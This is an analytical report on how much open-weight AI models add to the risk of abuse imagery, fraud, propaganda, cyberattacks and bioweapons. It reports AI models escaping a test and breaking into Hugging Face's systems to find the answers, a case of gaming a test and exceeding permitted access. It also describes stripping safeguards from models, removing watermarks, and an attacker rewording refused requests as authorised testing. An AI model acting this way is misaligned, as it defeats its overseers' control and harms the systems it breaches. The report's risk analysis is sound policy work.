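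The IWF, whose analysts are legally allowed to view and assess this material, has the best running count.

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not part of the half-year count |

The 2024 figure is IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 total. The half-year figure comes from BRF Nachrichten's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*, which correctly notes that it is 40 per cent higher than the count for all of 2025. However, 2025 was a low year for still images. The change in video was larger, and 65 per cent of the videos fell into the most severe legal category.

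The IWF notes that these counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. AI-generated material remains a relatively small share of everything the IWF handles. The counts are good evidence that the problem is growing, but they don't reliably measure its size.

Nobody has published a forensic count of how much synthetic abuse material comes from open models, so the evidence is expert observation. The IWF does not record which model produced a picture. Its analysts say that several open video models came out in 2025 and that offenders adopted them at once, and the organisation thinks this may have contributed to the rise. Casper and colleagues call modified open image models the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022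 as a "significant step-change" from earlier face-swapping tools, because people without technical expertise could misuse the new models too.

The most direct evidence comes from IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), which reports that analysts found 202 models available on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some were trained to reproduce identified victims of abuse, child actors or young influencers. Offenders can share these models only because someone published the weights of the base model. Users could trick a closed service into producing an abusive image, but they would not get a model they could share.

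How much harm open models add depends partly on whether synthetic pictures replace real ones. A few people have suggested that an open model might reduce some abuse this way, even while adding to the volume of images. The IWF rejects the idea that this material diverts offenders from other abuse. Its experts can often tell that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. This shows that much of the material has a real victim, though it doesn't settle what each viewer would have done otherwise, which is very hard to study.

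Developers could do more before release, but testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images is legally risky. In Britain, a tester who accidentally produced one could be committing an offence. The British government proposed rules in November 2025 to allow proper testing, according to IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'*. Such tests are more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can act on the results only before release.

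### Cloned voices and stolen money

Kapoor and colleagues chose a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone as their study of voice-cloning scams. Ovadya and Whittlestone expected criminals with and without technical training to imitate people's voices for money, and suggested that developers consider when to release such systems, and which parts. Since then, companies with closed models have made voice cloning a cheap consumer product. The American magazine Consumer Reports examined six of these products in 2025 and found that four had no technical barrier to cloning a voice without its owner's permission.

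Weak checks on commercial voice-cloning services lower the marginal risk of open voice models. A fraudster who can clone a grandson's voice on a commercial website with a false declaration and a few dollars gains little from downloading an open model except some privacy, because the website keeps a record of what he made and how he paid. If the commercial services tightened their checks, open models would become more attractive to him and their marginal risk would rise, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

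The tool used in a known case of misuse is rarely identified. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which all of his apparent colleagues were fakes. Nobody has publicly established which model the fraudsters used. Besides the fake video, the fraudsters needed to know who could authorise payments and needed bank accounts to receive the money. The employee made 15 transfers, and a delay on any of them would have given the company time to ring its real finance director.

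In most frauds that use a faked voice or face, making the fake is only one step, and often not the hardest. The criminal also has to find a victim, reach him at a vulnerable moment and get the money out before the bank reacts. An open model helps less directly with these steps than with the fake itself, so halving the cost of a convincing fake would not necessarily double the number of frauds.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

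Political deception in bulk has a better economic analysis. Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) compares what a propagandist pays for posts written by people, by a closed model whose developer monitors its users, and by an open model that nobody monitors. The propagandist still employs people in the last two cases, but they check the model's drafts and throw away the bad ones. Leaving out the small cost of computing, the central relation is roughly this:

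cost per usable post = cost of checking one draft ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose a propagandist can pay someone $1 to write a post or 24 cents to check one drafted by a model (all numbers here are invented). A usable post costs 30 cents with a closed model whose drafts are usable 80 per cent of the time, and 40 cents with an open model whose drafts are usable 60 per cent of the time. If the closed model's developer starts banning the propagandist's accounts, and replacing them adds 30 cents to every post, the closed model becomes the more expensive option at 60 cents a post.

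| Source of the posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| People | $1.00 |
| Closed model, unmonitored | $0.30 |
| Closed model, monitored | $0.60 |
| Open model | $0.40 |

Without an open model, the propagandist pays 60 cents, and monitoring accounts for 30 of them. With one, he switches and pays 40 cents, so monitoring adds only 10 cents to his cost. Musser's own estimates support this. They suggest that a model saves money if at least about a quarter of its output is usable, that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent, and that monitoring does little to deter propagandists once comparable open models exist.

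In the example, the open release saves the propagandist 20 cents a post compared with the monitored service. Whether that matters depends on the cost of distribution, which Musser left out and which is probably much larger. If distribution costs $3 a post, the total falls from $3.60 to $3.40, a drop of less than 6 per cent.

At least one propaganda network has made the switch that Musser's model predicts. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models instead of relying on Western AI companies. The network had added at least 200 websites since March. This is good evidence that monitoring drives some propagandists to open models, and that an open model can write enough articles for a large operation. But the number of websites is weak evidence of how many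 people read the articles, believed them or voted differently.

A single well-timed forgery poses a different problem from a large volume of articles. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. The political consultant behind the call had the recording made cheaply with ElevenLabs, a closed service, which suspended the account responsible. Regulators fined him $6 million. He could have had the same recording made with an open model, leaving no account to suspend, but he would still have needed a telephone company to carry the calls.

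The view that distribution is the bottleneck dates from a time when models mostly wrote text for people to post. Current open models can carry out long tasks with software tools, and the IWF already warns that such agents could help offenders build and maintain websites. If they can also run thousands of believable accounts, open models would make distribution easier too. Nobody seems to have measured this yet, but it could mean that distribution no longer limits the harm as much as the analysis assumes.

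### Why watermarks do not hold

Labels on AI-generated content would help against many of these deceptions, but nobody can enforce them on an open model. A text watermark usually relies on the program that runs the model, which favours words on a secret list when several words would do. A detector later checks whether a text contains suspiciously many of them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can use a program that doesn't do this.

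Early versions of Stable Diffusion added a watermark to their pictures in a separate step, and Thiel and colleagues discussed how people had disabled it. Stable Signature is a sturdier method that trains the watermark into the part of the model that produces the final picture, so there is no separate step to remove. But users can still edit or retrain the weights in that part, as Tse and colleagues note.

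The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic media to make the results identifiable, for example with watermarks. A developer of an open model could comply fully without preventing a determined propagandist from producing unmarked pictures. Watermarks would still help identify the large amount of synthetic content whose makers have no reason to remove them. But once people expect fakes to be labelled, an unlabelled fake looks more believable.

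### Where defenders can still step in

Sites that host derivative models have more power over image abuse than their record suggests. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. The site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse material and removed another five to ten models a month. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of models of real adults stayed up because Civitai's rules banned sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them.

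Civitai could have focused enforcement on the users who uploaded the most celebrity models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded such models, about half had uploaded only one each, and the other half accounted for roughly 96 per cent of the total. One user had uploaded 975. Civitai did not ban models of real people until May 2025. Copies later reappeared on Hugging Face, where they broke an existing rule against depicting people without their consent.

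Payment companies have leverage over businesses but very little over hobbyists. Civitai's card processor dropped it over adult content in the same month as the ban, which may have contributed to the decision. But the uploaders weren't motivated by money, as tips for all the celebrity models totaled only about $1,500. Cutting off payments can therefore hurt a nudifying app or a hosting site, but the people who make the derivatives would mostly carry on.

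Social networks can remove pictures, close accounts and check their advertising. IWF analysts learned that people had reached sites offering sexual chats with simulated children, accompanied by illegal images, by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. Ofcom, the British regulator, is requiring more sites, including pornography services, to check uploads against fingerprints of known abuse images, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

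Banks are the best remaining place to stop fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 each, so they have a financial reason to stop suspicious payments. The receiving bank pays half, which encourages it to look harder at the accounts that fraudsters use.

Criminal law can reach a person who has the model on his own computer, where no company can see him, but only after the police find him. Britain has gone furthest on child abuse material. By October 2026 it had banned people from adapting or sharing models to produce such material, and developing one carried up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). When the IWF published its report in the spring, no American federal law explicitly covered such models, and one US district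 court had found that private possession of AI-generated material may be constitutionally protected. The EU was still negotiating a ban.

### A verdict for each category

**Sexual images of adults.** The 2024 finding of considerable marginal risk still holds, and the evidence for it is now better. Open models let people who could not have trained one make sexual images of a specific person, and the response to Flux suggests that a new release can add to the harm even when many older open models are available. The case is weaker when open models are compared with closed services, because Grok showed how much harm a closed service can do.

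**Child sexual abuse material.** The marginal risk is high. The trade in models of known victims depends on open weights, and offenders quickly adopted the open video models of 2025. Having the missing forensic count could change the estimate of how much open models add, but would be very unlikely to bring it close to zero.

**Voice cloning and fraud.** The marginal risk from open models is unknown, but it is probably modest as long as commercial services run so few checks. Investigators seldom find out which tool a fraudster used, so recording the risk as low would be wrong. Better checks at the closed services would reduce fraud overall but increase open models' share of it.

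**Political deception.** Open models make propaganda cheaper to produce and weaken the effect of monitoring, and at least one state-aligned network has taken advantage of that. The added harm looks small so far, because reaching an audience costs more than writing for one. This judgement applies to 2024 and 2025 and should be revisited once someone measures how well open models can run the accounts, not just write the posts.

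## How much do open models add to the risk of cyberattacks?

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when attackers used them to automate the search for software flaws.

Potential attackers range from lone hackers to governments. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers had good tools even before open models, including fuzzers, which had been finding flaws for years, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing networks that anyone could download. Defenders could run the same tools first, and many layered their protections so that a flaw in one layer did not expose the rest.

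Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model, and it was unclear whether the AI tools advertised on the dark web ran on open models. Language models were already helping defenders by making fuzzers more thorough, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. The researchers expected such tools to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

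The verdict rested on three assumptions:

- Defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best flaw-finding tools, including those built on open models.
- Defenders would spend the money and time to use them.
- The balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

### From finding flaws to running an attack

The threat has widened since the 2024 case, which covered only the search for flaws. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. The attacker then has to get from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable.

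By the spring of 2026 the best closed models could write many exploits too. University researchers built a test called ExploitGym from 898 real flaws in popular software and asked models to turn each one into a working exploit. In results quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times, while every other model succeeded fewer than 15 times.

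Many break-ins don't require advanced methods. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Human criminals use the same methods, so the risk is already large without open models. An open model could add to it by letting more people attempt ordinary break-ins or letting each person try more targets.

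### Four to seven months behind

AISI's July 2026 comparison is the fullest public measurement of how good open models are at hacking. AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited a technical person who knew little about hacking, 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

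GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, where tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure a model's work. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

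These results produced the estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has more of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it is bad at keeping a long job going.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

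| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| A full-length run on The Last Ones | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| A short task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solve | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| A short task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solve | $12.50 | $0.28 |

One Opus run on the range costs as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro. The lower price is of little use to an attacker if V4-Pro gets stuck every time. On short tasks that both models always solve, however, V4-Pro saves money, which would matter most to a criminal repeating the same modest job against hundreds of targets.

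### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Until an open model catches up, defenders can use the closed model to fix weaknesses while its developer controls who else has access to the same capability. The open model's added risk, compared with that of a controlled closed model, comes from the weaknesses that remain unfixed when it is released.

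Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it repair 120 a month (both numbers are invented). If an open model catches up after eight months, the middle of AISI's older range, defenders will have repaired 960 flaws and left 40. If it catches up after five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, they will have repaired 660 and left 340, more than eight times as many for attackers to use. Defenders could still get down to 40 in the shorter time by repairing about 175 flaws a month.

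The actual situation is worse, because a patch protects only the users who install it. The lag also doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who has already bypassed the closed service's controls.

The risk from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. If closed models take a large step forward and open models follow five months later, attackers get a much better tool. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

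### Kimi K3 in July

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model is told about a flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a complete exploit.

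| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The closed models' score of 76 per cent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was clearly behind, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs on The Last Ones. The most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had completed two in the spring. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

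K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their main safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but paying customers get them with the safeguards on. For a criminal, the practical gap between K3 and the American services was therefore smaller than it appears from the scores.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at exploits may come from being trained on answers from one of Anthropic's models, which a US government adviser had accused Moonshot of doing. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about writing exploits. This is speculation, but if it is right, the filters on a closed service also delay hacking ability in open models trained on its answers, though they didn't delay Moonshot for long.

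### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June to which Anthropic restricts access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on one of them, a small company network called Doing Life, every machine runs antivirus software and weaker login methods are disabled. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the detailed results.

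| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version of Doing Life | One success | Came close, no success |
| Zero Energy, the hardest range | No success | No success |
| Cost of a successful attack | About $42 | Not published |
| Refusals | None, with the model as released | Tested with safeguards off |

With so few runs, the difference between three successes and two is not meaningful. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The $42 seems to be the cost of a successful run. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success, still very little compared with a human expert's pay.

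AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone who wants this kind of help does not need the copies with safeguards removed that are on Hugging Face.

Moonshot published the weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out, which fits the earlier estimate. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the skill available to everyone had risen. Open models therefore repeated at least part of the spring's advance.

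Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since gone further and beaten AISI's hardest range. Kovacs (2026) reported this at the start of December in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. GPT-6 Astra was already available in October, so if the lag holds, an open model should be able to beat that range in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also thinks open models will probably reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

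### What a practice network leaves out

None of these ranges has people defending it. The Last Ones also has no defensive software and does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. Its designers made sure that it could be completed, but a real company's network may offer no route to the attacker's goal, and a security team may remove the intruder after a few steps. AISI cautions that success on the December ranges does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

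Many real networks are not well defended, though, and the results probably apply better to a small firm that nobody monitors than to a bank. The tests may also understate the danger. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models in July, and thinks this made its results slightly too low. A criminal can also take over when the model gets stuck.

These weaknesses affect the success rates more than the lag. Both models face the same artificial network, so a comparison between them can be sound even if neither would do as well against a real company. The comparison is less sound if active defenders would hinder one model more than the other, for example because its activity is easier to detect. Nobody has published a test of whether they would.

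### Moonshot's attempt to trim hacking skills

Before openly releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version with that material included, which allows a direct comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

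| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is K3 with much more training, so the cuts could not have removed anything K3 had already learned. Writing exploits is also a form of programming, so Moonshot probably gave the model some of its hacking skill by training it to program better.

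DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already available as an open model, so on this test Moonshot's release added nothing to what attackers could download. The version without the cuts would have set a new high, which the cuts were meant to prevent. Whether or not Moonshot used the term, it based its release decision on marginal risk, with existing open models as the baseline.

The results on AISI's cyber ranges are more worrying. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 there. Moonshot may have kept the model weaker than the best earlier open models at exploiting a single flaw, but made it better than them at attacking a whole network, which also takes planning and persistence. A developer who wants to avoid adding risk has to test more than one skill.

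Someone could also restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on hacking material, much as OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks before its release. The cost of doing this for a model of this size is unknown. A criminal may decide that the missing 9.5 points are not worth the effort when V4.1-Flash is free.

### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), researchers believed this was the first documented large cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement.

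Anthropic noticed the activity in September because the group was using its service. It could investigate, ban the accounts and warn the affected organisations. It did not notice in time to prevent every break-in, but without those controls the campaign could have continued.

In a second case, closed services failed to stop an attacker. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of the usage rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. He reworded the requests, presented them as authorised security testing and carried on. Researchers at OALABS learned of him only because they were given a copy of the files he kept on a hacked computer.

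He had limited expertise. OALABS found that his prompts were often vague and that the model filled in the gaps. Uren thinks the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. If so, an open model would have added little for him, since the closed services were already helping. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 point that developers of closed models cannot easily tell criminals from security testers from their prompts.

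Anthropic tries to limit the risk of cyberattacks from its Mythos models by checking who is using them. An open model adds much more risk when it matches a Mythos model, as Kimi K3.1 Pro has just done, than when it matches an ordinary chatbot, because people who would fail Anthropic's checks can use the open model.

### Attacks with open models

Attacks with open models tend to be discovered by accident. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a DeepSeek model to direct attacks on servers in Asia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* quotes a Unit 42 director as saying that AI had dramatically increased the speed and scale of the hacker's campaigns. Breached.company reports that the hacker's own software had accidentally published his working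 files on the internet, including his target lists and attack logs; no AI company or victim had reported the attacks.

The same man also had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which he reached through an intermediary to make himself harder to trace. He connected to DeepSeek directly, so he apparently worried more about the American companies. If he was using DeepSeek's online service, his attack involved an open model but didn't depend on its published weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have spotted him.

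The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, mainly open models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the increase, and TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The groups reportedly like DeepSeek because it performs well and they can customise it. Of these two advantages, customisation is the one that openness provides.

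These cases are too few to show whether attackers use open or closed models more often. But Anthropic caught one campaign in progress, and no developer is known to have detected either of the attacks involving open models.

### What defenders get from open models

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's computers to look for the test's answers. The breach was an accident, and it involved closed models. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help investigate and contain it, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security.

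Filters on closed services can hinder defenders. An investigator may need to ask a model what a piece of malicious code does, and a filter that looks for malicious code may well block her request. An open model will answer, and she can run it on her own computers, so any stolen passwords or customer records in the evidence stay there.

Restricted access helps the defenders who have it, such as those who found more than 10,000 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, but it may exclude others for reasons unrelated to trust. Martin notes that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Nobody can cut off a hospital in Portugal from an open model this way. Low prices also help, because a volunteer who maintains widely used free software can afford a 28-cent check more easily than a $12.50 one.

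Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, makes the strongest argument on the other side, which is that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, and the attacker usually loses nothing if it fails. Defenders work on live systems, where an automated mistake can shut down the business they are trying to protect, so a person has to approve each risky step.

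His argument applies better to running a network than to finding flaws. A company can safely let a model search a copy of its software for flaws, and has to be careful only when it installs the repair. Open models should therefore help software makers a good deal, but be less helpful to the people who run computers at other organisations, where the attacks happen.

So far the benefits are easier to see than the harm. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks using such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), but Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming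 months. Closed models contributed to the repairs, and nobody has worked out how much open models contributed.

### The 2024 assumptions in December 2026

The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds only for those with access to the best closed models, who are four to seven months ahead of anyone relying on open ones. Defenders without this special access get each new open model on the same day as attackers.

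Investment has been uneven. Large software makers are clearly using the tools, since they have released record numbers of fixes. Smaller organisations often lack the staff to install updates promptly, let alone run a model on their own systems. For them, a large number of published fixes can even be dangerous, because attackers can learn from each one where unpatched machines are weak.

The assumption about the balance between attack and defence is the hardest to judge. Models have gone from helping search for flaws to completing attacks on simulated networks, which is about as dramatic a change as Kapoor and colleagues could have had in mind. As far as anyone could tell by early November, the number of real attacks had not risen to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out that same week, so the figures don't measure its effect.

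The 2024 rating of "low" added risk was reasonable for using the models of the time to find software flaws, but open models can now do more than it covers. They probably still add little to the risk from governments with their own hackers, who could attack without them and mainly gain speed and privacy. The added risk from less skilled criminals attacking poorly defended organisations is probably substantial compared with a closed model that has strict access controls. Its size is unknown, because nobody has measured how often such criminals succeed against real networks with an open model, or how many of them would otherwise have found a closed service that allowed the attack.

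## How much do open models add to the risk of biological and chemical weapons?

Someone can attack a computer network entirely from a computer, but making a biological or chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a language model can't provide. How much an open model adds to the risk therefore depends on how far good advice can make up for a lack of skill, and on who controls the materials.

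Biological and chemical weapons need separate assessments because they require different materials and defenders can stop them at different points. Unlike a chemical, an infection can also spread from person to person. Nearly all the published evidence on how open models affect weapons risk is about biology, so the risk they add for chemical weapons is mostly unknown.

### The 2023 claim about pandemic agents

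*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an event at which 17 people played would-be bioterrorists. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose that virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it, so it would probably not spread if somebody released it.

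Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open model: Meta's chat version and a copy altered to stop it from refusing. The organisers told participants to state their malicious aims openly. A future model with perfect safeguards would refuse all such requests, and Meta's version refused nearly all of them. The altered copy nearly always complied. No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came very close.

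Removing the safeguards cost about $200, while training the model cost roughly $5 million. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable future models would give many people access to pandemic agents, no matter how good the safeguards were. They acknowledged that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that capable.

The part of the claim about safeguards has held up well, since people now strip them from new open models within days. The event could not test the other part, that a capable model lets people do what they otherwise couldn't, because no group worked without a model. Adding skill may also be harder than removing refusals. The researchers spent about $20 more training the altered copy on virology papers, and it did not become noticeably more accurate or capable.

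### Whether information is the barrier

Gopal and colleagues agree with the usual objection that the information was already public. They argue that a model still saves people from searching through many papers and explains what the papers mean, so a person can quickly find out whether an idea is feasible. Someone who learns in an afternoon that a plan might work may pursue it further than someone who gives up on the search. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many more people would try.

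A stronger reply is that knowledge is not the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus. If written advice can't replace practice, a model will add few people to that number.

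RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes this. It reports that three models from 2024, including the open Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance when questioned about a test case involving a known virus. It argues that models can put into words much of what makes technical work succeed. The conversations are good evidence that the advice was accurate, but not that a beginner could follow it.

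The null results that RAND and OpenAI reported in 2024 did not settle the matter either, because both studies tested planning and finding information instead of laboratory work. The models they tested are also now so old that the results are only of historical interest.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether a model's advice helps beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

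The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

The second group had access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. All were closed models, but the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) were off. The trial therefore better reflects the help people would get from an equally capable open model than the help ordinary customers would get from these closed ones.

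| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. So few people completed the core tasks that the result is consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

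The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that using a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped beginners a little, and a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely.

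An attacker would face barriers that the trial left out. The researchers provided a working laboratory and its supplies, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project.

### Why novices gained more at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked only at a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The gap between 4.16 and the laboratory figure of 1.4 suggests that much of the benefit disappears when people have to work with their hands, though the two are not strictly comparable because accuracy on a question and success at a laboratory task are different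 measures.

The records from the laboratory trial give some reasons. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, which are hard for beginners to recognise.

These obstacles may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. The benefit could grow as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

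Trained people might gain more than beginners, since they can spot a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists. This gap is serious because someone already close to being able to make a weapon needs much less help than a beginner.

### Newer models and untested open ones

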